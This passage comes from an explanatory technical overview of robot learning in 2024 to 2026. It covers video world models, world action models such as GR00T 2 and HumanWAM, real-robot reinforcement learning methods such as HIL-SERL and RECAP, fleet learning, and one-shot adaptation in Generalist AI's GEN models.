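A physics engine, the program inside a conventional simulator, keeps a list of objects with their positions, speeds and weights. It calculates the next state $x_{t+1}$ from the current state $x_t$, the robot's command $a_t$ and physical properties $\mu$ such as friction:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t,\mu)$$

A world model trained on video has no such list. It takes the images so far, $o_{\le t}$, and the command, and generates the next image:

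$$o_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid o_{\le t},a_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $\sim$ means the model draws one image at random, with more likely images coming up more often.

A cup can't vanish in a physics engine, and the program tracks the cup's exact position, so it can check whether the robot has put it in the sink. But someone has to build the scene, and the engine can't simulate anything its equations leave out. A world model can start from a photo of a kitchen, and its training videos may include pouring water and stretching dough, but its scenes aren't guaranteed to stay consistent. *NVIDIA Open Models Invite Researchers to Break Ground Across Fields* (Liu, 2026) explains that a room can look different when the camera turns back to it, and describes WorldTrace, a tool that reuses scenes the model has already generated.

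The computation a world model needs depends on what it predicts. The one that Bohlinger and Peters used for humanoid walking ran much faster than a physics simulator, but it predicted only the robot's own state. Predicting images takes far more computation. DreamDojo, a video world model from a project led by NVIDIA, generates about 10 frames a second even after its developers compressed it for speed. The physics simulator Isaac Gym ran a simulated humanoid at about 200,000 steps a second, but without drawing images. The gap is much smaller when a policy needs realistic camera images, because conventional simulators also slow down a lot when they have to draw them.

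### Plausible and wrong

A video model learns to produce images that resemble real ones, but physical errors can change those images only slightly. A cup dropped from a height of 1 meter hits the floor after 0.45 seconds. If it takes 0.6 seconds in a generated video, gravity in that video is 5.6 meters per second squared, a little over half its real strength, and most viewers probably wouldn't notice. Errors in a grip can be even harder to see. In an image of 128 by 128 pixels, 20 pixels, or about 0.1 percent of the picture, may show whether a finger touches the cup.

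Some of the information the model needs isn't in the picture. A full milk carton looks the same as an empty one until someone lifts it, so the model can only generate one of several likely outcomes.

Liu describes PhyProbe, a test that scores whether generated videos obey the laws of physics. Its scores agree closely with people's judgments, and developers can use the scores to choose training videos. But people may overlook errors such as a cup that falls too slowly, which would make their judgments an imperfect standard.

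Researchers developed PhyProbe with Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of open world models, which many robotics projects build on. According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, the company trained Cosmos 3 on 767 million images, 348 million videos of real-world motion and 8 million samples that include actions.

### DreamGen: made-up demonstrations

DreamGen, which NVIDIA researchers published in May 2025, uses a world model to produce training data in four steps. Developers first fine-tune a video model on recordings of their own robot, so that it draws the robot's body and movements correctly. They then give the model a starting picture and an instruction, such as "pour the water", and it generates a video of the robot doing the task. A second network estimates the commands that would have produced the motion in the video. Finally, the developers train a policy on the videos and estimated commands, as they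 would on recordings of a person teleoperating the robot.

The network that recovers the commands is usually an inverse dynamics model. It works in the opposite direction from a physics engine, predicting a motion from pictures taken before and after it. It can learn from ordinary robot recordings, where the true commands are known. Recovering commands is easier here than from video of people, because the pictures already show the robot's own body and nobody has to convert human hand movements into robot joint movements.

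*DreamGen* reported that a humanoid performed 22 new behaviors after people had teleoperated it only on picking things up and putting them down. The robot succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts on average, but its training included no recordings of a robot doing those behaviors. It learned what behaviors such as pouring look like from a video model, which had trained on far more video than any robot dataset contains. NVIDIA then added DreamGen videos to the training data of its general robot model, *GR00T N1.5* (2025), and tested it on 12 tasks that required actions new to the robot.

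The method's weakness is that it has no built-in check on its results. When NVIDIA copied demonstrations in a conventional simulator, the software ran each copy and deleted the ones that failed. A generated video in which the water misses the glass by a centimeter, or the bottle passes through a finger, goes into the training data unless a person or a program like PhyProbe catches it.

### DreamDojo: a simulator made from video

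Researchers can also train or test a policy inside a world model. The model generates the next image from the policy's command, and the policy acts on that image as if it came from a camera. This works only if the model correctly predicts the results of commands, including bad ones, but most video contains no record of commands.

The developers of DreamDojo, published in February 2026, got around this by using 44,000 hours of video from cameras that people wore, VentureBeat reported. DreamDojo learned to predict the next frame from the current one and a motion code, which was inferred from the video and stood in for a command. The Toyota researchers had tested similar codes. The developers then trained the model on a small amount of data from a particular robot, which taught it to respond to that robot's real commands. This final step can be short. *Ropedia W0* (2026) describes a later world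 model, pretrained on human video, that was adapted to one robot dataset with a single clip and 50 training steps before testing.

DreamDojo lets developers compare policies without running a robot. It can also help a robot plan. The robot proposes several motions, the model generates a video of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted outcome.

Training a policy in a video model with reinforcement learning (RL) is riskier than testing one there. RL tends to exploit errors in conventional simulators, and video models have more kinds of error. For example, a policy might learn to close the fingers near an object instead of grasping it, because the model usually draws the object in the gripper anyway. During testing, the policy does not adapt to the model's mistakes, but one that already makes unusual motions could still get a misleading score.

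### Predicting the video and the motion together

A world action model does not use a separate world model. It predicts the future video and the robot's commands in a single network.

The argument for world action models is that video teaches a model more about motion than pictures and text do. A VLA is built on a vision-language model, which learned from pictures and text what a shoelace is and what "untie" means, but much less about how a lace moves when someone pulls one end. A world action model is usually built on a video generator, which was trained on footage of many things moving.

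For each decision, a typical world action model works as follows:

1. It compresses the current camera images. In one version of *EgoWAM* (2026), a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers, becomes 4,096 numbers.
2. It takes the compressed images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and fills the places for future images and future commands with random noise.
3. Over several steps, it turns the noise into a short video and a chunk of commands, using the same kind of method with which π0 produces commands alone.
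4. The robot carries out some of the commands and takes new pictures, and the model starts again from those. It no longer needs the predicted video.

In step 3, the developers decide which parts of the network can use information from which other parts. *Ego4WAM* (2026) compares a simpler design, in which the commands depend only on the current images, with one in which they can also depend on the predicted images. With the second design, the model in effect predicts what should happen and then finds a motion that would cause it. In both designs, the predicted images do not depend on the commands.

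Let $v$ be the future video, $a$ the commands, $o$ what the robot currently observes and $\ell$ the instruction. By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$p(v,a\mid o,\ell)=p(v\mid o,\ell)\;p(a\mid v,o,\ell).$$

The first factor on the right describes how the scene will look as the task is done. The second describes which commands lead there, which is what an inverse dynamics model predicts. A video of someone opening a jar can train the first factor even if nobody recorded the person's hand motion, because the training target is the next frames of the video. Only the second factor needs recordings of commands.

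The training loss follows the same division:

$$L=L_{\text{video}}+m\,\lambda\,L_{\text{action}}$$

$L_{\text{video}}$ and $L_{\text{action}}$ are the errors in the predicted video and commands, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the command error. The switch $m$ is 1 for recordings that include motion and 0 for plain video. A VLA learns nothing about motion from a clip with $m=0$ unless someone first labels it.

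Clips with motion labels can train both factors, and *Open-HumanWAM* used hand-motion labels for its whole collection of human video. The wearer's head movements cause trouble here, as they did for hand tracking. One version of *EgoWAM* predicts the 3D motion of points in the scene instead of pictures. It ignores points that move less than 10 millimeters in human video, since leftover head motion could explain movements that small, and less than 2 millimeters in robot recordings. The 10-millimeter cutoff presumably also removes some of the small finger adjustments that hold an object.

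### GR00T 2

NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, a world action model built on Cosmos, at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin on November 9, 2026. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that NVIDIA pretrained it on about 403,000 hours of video from cameras that people wore, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. About 95 percent of the hours came from people working without a robot.

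NVIDIA trained versions on different amounts of human video and compared them on 72 tasks with real robots. As the amount of video grew, the average share of a task that the robot completed rose from 50 to 70 percent. These figures are not success rates, because they include partly completed tasks.

The company then chose 50 tasks that the robot had never performed and measured average success before and after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations of each.

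| Demonstrations per task | Average success | Average failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |

NVIDIA announced a different figure for the first row, saying that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks without demonstrations. Docca specifies that this counts every task the robot completed at least once. If the two figures come from the same attempts, the robot never completed ten of the tasks and succeeded about half the time on the other 40.

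Five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data, so the tasks were short, each lasting about half a minute at most. A robot that succeeds at a half-minute task 95 percent of the time would not necessarily get through an hour of such tasks without help.

GR00T 2 can also learn a task from demonstrations by a different body. After people demonstrated a chemistry task with their own hands, the robot lined a funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65 percent of attempts, though nobody had teleoperated it through the task. A robot arm assembled a toy truck in 60 percent of attempts after demonstrations with handheld grippers only. In both cases the model still needed some general recordings of the robot's own movements to learn how that body responds to commands. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* says moving to a new kind of robot usually takes fine-tuning, and calls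 transfer between very different bodies an open problem.

For longer tasks, NVIDIA used a reasoning model to plan and check the work, while GR00T 2 carried out the individual motions. If a part falls, the reasoning model can respond before the work continues. The robot tried to assemble three kinds of toy, with 100 attempts at each. For each kind, it succeeded 97 or 98 times with the reasoning model and 71 to 84 times without it.

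Other companies have started adapting GR00T 2. Docca reports that MicroAGI post-trained it with RL to swap Ethernet cables, using a simulation that AI agents helped build and calibrate. This is close to the method Vedder proposed, but the announcement gives no success rate.

### An open recipe

*Open-HumanWAM* describes a smaller project whose methods other researchers can examine. A team from NVIDIA and universities in China, Singapore and the United States pretrained their model on 50,000 hours of human video, about an eighth of what GR00T 2 used. Roughly four fifths of the video came from the internet and the rest from four datasets with hand tracking. The average clip lasts five seconds.

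They did not map human fingers to robot joints. They described people and robots with the same 16 numbers instead, eight for each hand: three for its position, four for its rotation and one for how far it is open. For a person, the last number comes from the distance $d$ between the thumb and index fingertips:

$$g=\frac{d-d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}}-d_{\text{closed}}}$$

The software limits $g$ to between 0 and 1. If a closed hand has a gap of 1 centimeter and an open one has 9, a gap of 5 centimeters gives 0.5, and a robot gripper copying it would open halfway. This makes recordings from many sources compatible, but it discards the movements of the other fingers, and those movements were useful in *EgoScale*.

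The project pretrained two models, HumanWAM-Vanilla on human video alone and HumanWAM-Goal on both human and robot data. HumanWAM-Goal also receives a picture of the desired result, as π0.7 can. When the researchers changed only the picture, the same model could work toward a different result. After post-training, it could also use a goal picture taken from a person's point of view.

The developers post-trained both models on tidy simulated scenes, then tested them in tidy scenes and in randomized ones.

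| Model | Tidy scenes | Randomized scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanWAM-Vanilla | 92.1% | 68.9% |
| HumanWAM-Goal | 92.7% | 84.6% |

The richer pretraining made almost no difference in familiar conditions but removed about half of the failures in unfamiliar ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the robot data from that of the goal pictures. Without any post-training, HumanWAM-Goal succeeded only 13.9 percent of the time on the same benchmark.

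The real-robot results are harder to compare with NVIDIA's, because the tasks and robots differ:

| | GR00T 2 | HumanWAM-Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human video | about 403,000 hours | 45,900 hours |
| Robot and gripper data | about 33,500 hours | 14,600 hours |
| Real tasks without demonstrations | 40% on 50 tasks | 30.5% on 20 tasks |
| Release | 100,000 hours of video, with weights and code planned for December | video, code and trained models |

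### Is predicting the video worth the cost?

The most common objection to world action models is that generating video takes too long. A robot needs a new chunk of commands several times a second, and video contains far more data than the commands do. To reduce the delay, NVIDIA made GR00T 2 Turbo, a smaller version that takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction on the computer inside a Unitree G1 humanoid. A faster controller then turns the output into whole-body movements. For comparison, π0 took 73 milliseconds on a gaming chip. Other developers let the model plan the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one.

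Robots need less compute to run if their models generate video only during training. *EgoWAM* discards its video component when the robot runs. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes World Tokens, which does the same, and LaWAM, which predicts a compact description of the next goal instead of a full picture. A robot can skip the video only if its commands don't depend on the predicted images, and it then can't use the video to plan. If it performs as well without the video, most of the benefit must come from what the network learned while predicting it.

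Physical errors matter less in a world action model than in DreamGen or DreamDojo. The robot takes a new picture after each chunk, so a wrong prediction affects about a second of motion before the model predicts again from the new image. This helps little with tasks like handling an egg, which a robot can crush within a second, and the video doesn't show force. NVIDIA lists depth and stereo cameras as possible remedies for weak spatial precision, but they wouldn't measure force either.

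The evidence that world action models beat VLAs comes largely from the companies and teams that build them. NVIDIA says GR00T 2 succeeds at new tasks in new places more than twice as often as leading VLAs. 易 cautions that GR00T 2's results come mostly from experiments NVIDIA selected itself, and that the model has not shown long-term reliability in complex industrial settings. In the academic comparison by Yuan and colleagues, adding human video helped a VLA and a world action model by nearly the same amount. *OpenWAM* (2026), an open study of how to pretrain world action models, describes designs that combine VLAs and world action models as among the most promising directions.

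Public benchmarks are a partial answer. Liu reported in December that GR00T 2 ranked first on three of them, covering dexterity, household tasks and factory work, but a rank doesn't show a buyer how often the robot succeeds. On RoboDojo, the dexterity benchmark, HumanWAM-Vanilla completed only 14.2 percent of its attempts, a result its developers call competitive.

Independent tests would provide stronger evidence about GR00T 2, but they require its weights. Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, reported in November that NVIDIA would release the weights in December but had not yet announced a license. NVIDIA listed GR00T 2 among its open models on December 1. The weights may still not have been out on December 7, when Liu's overview linked only to a project page for GR00T 2 but to a download page for the navigation model Alpamayo 2 Edge. Researchers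 can already test and retrain the models from *Open-HumanWAM* and *OpenWAM*, whose developers have released their weights and training code.

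## 2024 to 2026: practice on real robots

GR00T 2's 95 percent success rate on short tasks is too low for long jobs, because a robot that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $n$ steps in a row with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

The formula treats the steps as independent, but in practice a mistake at one step often makes the next step harder.

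### Why imitation alone is unreliable

Errors compound in large robot models, as they did for the simulated hand that learned to hammer. Physical Intelligence reported in its announcement of *π\*0.6* (2025) that demonstrations alone can fairly easily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

Suppose a policy makes one decision a second during a five-minute task, and one decision in 1,000 goes wrong. If the policy can't recover, it fails 26 percent of its attempts and loses an average of 41 of the 300 seconds to situations it can't handle. If it can recover within a second, the average loss falls to 0.3 seconds. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and $T$ decisions, the lost time is roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$ without recovery and $\varepsilon T$ with it, so doubling the length of a task quadruples the lost time if the policy can't recover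 but only doubles it if it can.

Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries, because skilled operators seldom make the policy's mistakes. A large enough collection can still work, and Generalist AI reached 99 percent success on some tasks with more than 550 hours of data for them. Training the policy to copy its own attempts doesn't help, since it would learn to repeat its mistakes. It needs either a person to show it what to do instead or a signal showing which of its actions were good.

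### Taking over when the robot goes wrong

The first option is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011. The policy controls the robot, an expert provides the right action for each situation the policy gets into, and the developers add these actions to the training data and retrain the policy. Developers use the same idea to train walking robots from a teacher policy in a simulator.

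A person can't easily tell from a picture the right angle for every joint. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the person instead watches the robot, takes over by teleoperation when something goes wrong, and hands control back. The recording shows how to recover from the kinds of problems this policy runs into.

This requires a person's constant attention, although software can divide that attention among robots. *Physical AI* describes Sirius-Fleet, which uses a world model to predict when a robot is about to fail and then calls a person. Corrections also can't fix everything. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note that taking over disrupts the motion, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it does little for subtler qualities such as speed. Their operators found it hard to correct the robot once it folded T-shirts almost as fast as they did.

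### Reinforcement learning with a person nearby

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines human corrections with reinforcement learning on a real robot. HIL-SERL learns one task at a time.

A person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of the task finished and 1,000 of it unfinished. A small network learns to distinguish the two in camera images, usually with more than 95 percent accuracy, and its output is the only reward for completing the task. The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practicing. The person takes over when the robot gets stuck or is about to get into trouble, often at first and less over time.

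The computer keeps two collections of experience. One holds the demonstrations and corrections, and the other holds everything that happened during practice. Each training update draws half of its examples from each, so the few human examples keep a large influence. A critic network $Q$ learns to predict the future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ by moving its prediction toward

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

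where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Because $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that come later, the policy also learns to be quick. With $\gamma=0.99$, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and one after 100 steps is worth 0.37.

Practice involves random motions, which could damage a computer part. Luo and colleagues therefore limit how far the arm's target position can be from its actual position, which caps the force that the spring-like controller can apply.

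They compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning on the same amount of human data:

| Task | Practice time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
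| Putting a timing belt on pulleys | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | | 49.7% | 100% |

The trained robots also worked 1.8 times as fast on average. But the tests covered a narrow range of conditions. In several tasks the robot started with the part already in its gripper, and each policy could do only one task. Most later systems also rely on people. In September 2026, *ReF-HIL* (2026) still started each of its five tasks with 20 human demonstrations and a person ready to step in.

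### RECAP: learning from good and bad attempts

Physical Intelligence developed RECAP to improve a whole vision-language-action model (VLA) through practice. The method starts from a model with a four-billion-parameter vision-language part and an 860-million-parameter action expert. Amin and colleagues pretrained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task. Robots then practiced that task, and in some attempts an operator stepped in to help. A person labeled each attempt a success or a failure.

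That label doesn't show which action caused a failure. If a robot picks up the filter handle of an espresso machine at a bad angle, it may fail much later, when it tries to lock the handle into the machine. RECAP addresses this with a value model, a smaller network that takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts how the attempt will go. Each control step subtracts one point until the robot succeeds, and a failure subtracts a large extra penalty. The value $V$ of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps the robot still needs, or a very low number if the model predicts failure.

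The developers then compare predictions 50 steps, or one second, apart. The advantage of what the robot did in that second is

$$A=V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)-50,$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observed at step $t$. (The developers scale the values to lie between −1 and 0, but the idea is the same.) Suppose the model predicts that an espresso will take another 4,000 steps. If the robot grips the handle well and the prediction falls to 3,900, the advantage is $-3{,}900+4{,}000-50=50$, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it grips the handle badly and the prediction rises to 4,600, the advantage is −650. The bad grip gets the blame even though the failure comes later.

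Each action then gets a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The developers usually set the cutoff so that about 40 percent of the actions from practice count as positive. For T-shirts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, they counted only about the best 10 percent. They always label human corrections positive because they assume experts correct well.

The VLA trains on all of the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its input, so it learns which motions go with each label. When the robot is running, the developers always set the label to "Advantage: positive", which lets the policy do better than the average of its training data. π0.7's labels for speed and quality work in a similar way.

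Amin and colleagues also tried two common RL methods on the same data. PPO, the standard algorithm for walking in simulation, needs the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for a model that uses flow matching. Training was stable only when the researchers kept changes to the model very small, and the model then improved little. The other method, which gives good actions more weight and largely ignores bad ones, produced slow policies.

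| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 per round without help, two rounds | success above 90%, 50% more items per hour |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 without help, 287 with corrections | more than twice as many per hour, about half the failures |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 without help, 429 with corrections | more than twice as many per hour, about half the failures |
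| Assembling and labeling boxes | 600 seconds | 600 without help and 360 with corrections per round, two rounds | about 90% success at folding and at labeling, twice as many per hour |

If each attempt ended by the time limit, the espresso attempts took at most 47 robot-hours and a round of box assembly at most 160. Practice does not always help right away. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the original policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it succeeded 97 percent of the time.

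Physical Intelligence also ran the trained robots for long periods. One folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, and another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate maker. The research paper says the espresso robot ran for 13 hours straight, but the company's announcement says it worked for 18 hours, from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Neither explains the difference. The length of the run doesn't show that every drink was good.

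A 90 percent success rate is still too low for most unattended work. If each round halved the failures, reaching 99 percent would take three or four more rounds, and Amin and colleagues tested only two. People still had to reset the scene, judge the results and step in.

### Minutes of practice, or many robots

In March 2026 Physical Intelligence published a faster method for learning the most delicate part of a task, in *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL*. The method first trains the large model to output one compact summary of what it has computed from the images, called an RL token, and then keeps the model fixed. Two small networks use this summary, one to propose changes to the large model's planned motion and the other to predict how well the result will work. They are small enough to update hundreds of times a second on the robot, so the robot can improve after every attempt.

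The company tested the method on driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The delicate stages ran up to three times as fast as before. For the Ethernet cable, the median attempt took 228 control steps with the original model, 146 with a person steering the robot, and 66 after practice. The practice used 15 minutes of robot data, but the whole session lasted two hours because of scene resets and other overhead.

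Using more robots also speeds up training, but less than proportionally. *Physical AI* describes SOP, in which several robots send their attempts and corrections to one computer that keeps updating a shared policy. Reaching 80 percent success took 174 minutes with one robot, 127 with two and 72 with four. Total robot time rose from 174 minutes with one robot to 288 with four, probably in part because robots running the same policy make many of the same mistakes.

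Fleets grew quickly in 2026. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) used 16 robots for tasks such as stocking groceries and making tea and juice, and collected about 60 robot-hours in a four-hour session. In October, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) described training across 96 robots. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026), the robots learned mostly from each other's successes instead of from human demonstrations. The researchers began, however, with a π0 model that people had already improved through corrections.

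### Robots that learn on the job

Researchers arranged all of this practice. Robotics companies hope to collect data as a side effect of robots doing paid work. The data would improve the robots, which would attract more customers and bring in more data, a cycle the industry calls a data flywheel. A fleet of 100 robots working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would record 200,000 hours in a year, not far below the 270,000 hours Generalist AI had collected by late 2025. But most of those hours would show the same job going well, which teaches a policy little.

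The loop is hard to start because of the chicken-and-egg problem Deepak Pathak described. He told Understanding AI that companies first need a way to gather data at scale without deploying robots commercially, and that the first company to find one could gain a big advantage.

Remote helpers partly answer Pathak's objection. In Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026), the startup Ultra writes that a robot running π0.6 packed customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that is a share of working time, a person stepped in for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and one helper could cover at most 28 robots. Each intervention also provides data on a situation the policy couldn't handle. But Ultra could start at that level only because Physical Intelligence had already collected tens of thousands of hours of data, so the objection still applies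 to whoever builds the first model.

The companies' own reports are the main evidence on whether any fleet has made the loop work. *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, 董's coverage of an industry forum in Shanghai in July 2026, includes two of these reports.

| Company | Job | Reported performance | Reported gain from the company's own data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weave | folding laundry at a San Francisco laundromat | not given as a number | 50% fewer interventions and 42% fewer missed grasps per load |
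| Ultra | packing orders in US warehouses | a full shift at 96.4% autonomy | more items packed per hour |
| Dyna Robotics | folding napkins | over 800 napkins in 24 hours without help | not reported |
| AgiBot | an electronics production line in Nanchang, China | about 65,000 operations over six days, 99.99% success | not reported |

Weave's result is the best evidence for the loop. It compares two versions of π0.6, only one of which had pretraining data that included Weave's, so the data probably caused the improvement. Weave does not say how many loads it tested or how much of the data came from paid work rather than demonstrations recorded for training. Ultra says its interventions continuously produce data for the next model. Both companies measured their own robots, and Physical Intelligence, which supplies the model, published the results.

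AgiBot's figure implies only six or seven failures in 65,000 operations, but it measures how reliable the robots were, not whether they learned from the work. 董 also cautions that success in a standardized factory process is not the same as general ability. Dyna does use failures for training. Its chief scientist told the forum that a reward model detects when something has gone wrong, and the company then collects recordings of recoveries from similar situations.

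People still do much of the work of training robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how its partners record demonstrations, train the model, test the robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next. After the startup Almond did this for four days, its robot could smooth the edges of spacers that go into the robot itself. An independently measured count of interventions per hour that keeps falling as a fleet works would be more convincing, but no company has published one yet.

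### Practicing for real or in simulation

| | Real robots | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | one hour of practice per robot-hour, minus resets | up to 2,000 times real time for walking, about real time per chip for handling objects with cameras |
| Cost | a robot and usually a person | about $2 to $5 per hour for handling objects |
| Safety | a mistake can break parts or the robot | nothing breaks |
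| Who judges success | a person, or a network trained on examples | the program, which knows where everything is |
| Physics | correct | approximate, and worst for cloth, liquids and tight fits |

With an operator at $20 an hour and a robot at $10, the two-hour Ethernet session would cost $60, or $240 per hour of robot data. That is about 50 to 120 times the price of simulated data, but $60 is cheap for a skill that a factory will use every day. Simulation and real practice also combine well, as SPARR showed by correcting simulated assembly policies with half an hour of real practice.

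Judging success is a bigger obstacle for robots that practice unsupervised. Google's arms could check their own grasps, but folding has no such simple test, so Amin and colleagues had people rate the results. A trained classifier can replace the human raters, but even one that is right 95 percent of the time may reward some failures, and RL will then reinforce the behavior that led to them. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples to fix such classifier errors.

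At two hours each, 1,000 household tasks would take one person about a year, so the number of tasks alone doesn't prove Vedder's point that people can't keep correcting robots for every new one. But a skill practiced in one kitchen may not work in the next, and repeating the practice in 1,000 homes would take about 1,000 person-years. Real practice could still scale if its results carried over. π0.7 is a partial example, since it matched the RECAP specialists after training on recordings of them, but Ai and colleagues have not measured how much of that skill carries over to a home where no robot has practiced.

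## 2025 and 2026: how much data, time and compute a new task takes

The two hours a robot took to learn to plug in an Ethernet cable don't include the tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations that Physical Intelligence had already collected. A company that reports a fall in "training time" may mean any of four quantities: the time people spend recording data, the time computers spend on pretraining, the data and time needed to adapt the pretrained model to a new task, or the simulated experience a computer produces in an hour.

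| Quantity | Earlier figure | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording data | DROID, 2024: 350 hours in a year | Generalist AI, late 2025: over 10,000 hours a week |
| Pretraining | OpenVLA, 2024: 14 days on 64 chips | GEN-1.5, 2026: more than eight months, number of chips undisclosed |
| Adapting to a new task | GEN-0, 2025: 5.6 to more than 550 hours of task data | GEN-1.5, 2026: five minutes of data, or one demonstration |
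| Simulated walking per hour on one chip | ANYmal, 2019: 54 hours | ANYmal, 2021: about 2,500 hours |

The developers measured all of these themselves. Recording sped up only because more people do it. Pretraining takes longer than it did.

Simulation sped up far less for handling objects than for walking. Large totals of simulated experience can also be misleading. RoboHorizon's *Skild AI Teaches Robots to Cook by Making Them Watch YouTube* (2026) quotes Skild as saying it acquires "a millennium of experience within days". At 2,500 times real time per chip, 50 chips would need about three days, so the claim is plausible for walking. But OpenAI's robot hand practiced for 13,000 simulated years and still failed most of its full Rubik's cube scrambles.

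Adaptation fell the most, and Generalist AI's three models show how.

### GEN-1: an hour of robot data

GEN-0 did best with hundreds of hours of task data. In April 2026 Generalist AI announced GEN-1, which it had pretrained on half a million hours of recordings and then adapted to each task with about one hour of robot data. The company published separate success rates for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
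| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

These averages match the company's headline claim of 99 percent against 64 percent, so that claim seems to be based on three tasks. The company says that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent.

The hour of data had to teach the model both the task and the robot's body. GEN-0's announcement listed robots among the sources of its data, but Generalist AI now says that the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 trained on no robot data, only on recordings from devices that people wore. The company doesn't say whether the models trained on recordings of people doing the same three tasks, which wouldn't count as robot data. More pretraining probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because GEN-1 also used reinforcement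 learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model.

GEN-1 also packed blocks over 1,800 times in a row without a person stepping in, and folded 200 boxes and 86 T-shirts. If a robot succeeds $n$ times in a row, one can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below $3/n$. That gives upper limits of 0.17 percent for the blocks, 1.5 percent for the boxes and 3.5 percent for the T-shirts. These limits are probably too low, since the company chose which runs to show.

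Two months earlier, an outside assessment, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), found that developers still had to fine-tune models on each of the harder tasks. For the Robot Olympics, a set of challenges such as opening a lock with a key, Physical Intelligence mostly used under nine hours of data per task, and its robots succeeded about 52 percent of the time. The drop from nine hours to one may partly reflect easier tasks, since turning a key is harder than packing a phone.

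NVIDIA also measured improvement with little data. After fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations per task in a simulated kitchen, its GR00T N1 model scored 17.4 and the successor, N1.5, scored 47.5. On another simulated benchmark, the score rose only from 43.2 to 47.4.

### GEN-1.5: showing the robot once

In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a robot that could attempt a new task after one demonstration, with no further training. The model's context window, the recent input it can use at once, is 30 seconds long. A person does the task with a pair of handheld grippers for 3 to 12 seconds, and an operator puts the recorded video and motions into the window. The company calls this a physical prompt. The rest of the window holds the robot's current sensor input, and the robot starts immediately.

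Generalist AI tested ten short tasks, including unzipping a pencil pouch, taking money out of a purse, folding paper, stacking two cups and turning a phone over (IoT Tech News, 2026).

| Adaptation | Data per task | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | one demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds | 59% on average |
| One gradient step | 1 minute | 66.5%, on one task |
| Ten gradient steps | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 83% on average |

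A gradient step is one update of the model's parameters. Earlier robot models typically took tens of thousands of steps to learn a task, at least a thousand times more than the ten used here. Those ten steps changed the parameters by less than 0.15 percent. Generalist AI concludes that the model already had nearly all of the skill and needed only a small update to use it.

The lightly tuned models could also improvise. After five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot did the same with a banana. When given a dustpan, it used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and found no dustpan used this way, although the descriptions may have left out such a case. Improvisation isn't always welcome, and some models trained only to put one block in a bowl started sorting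 blocks by color.

### How a demonstration can work without training

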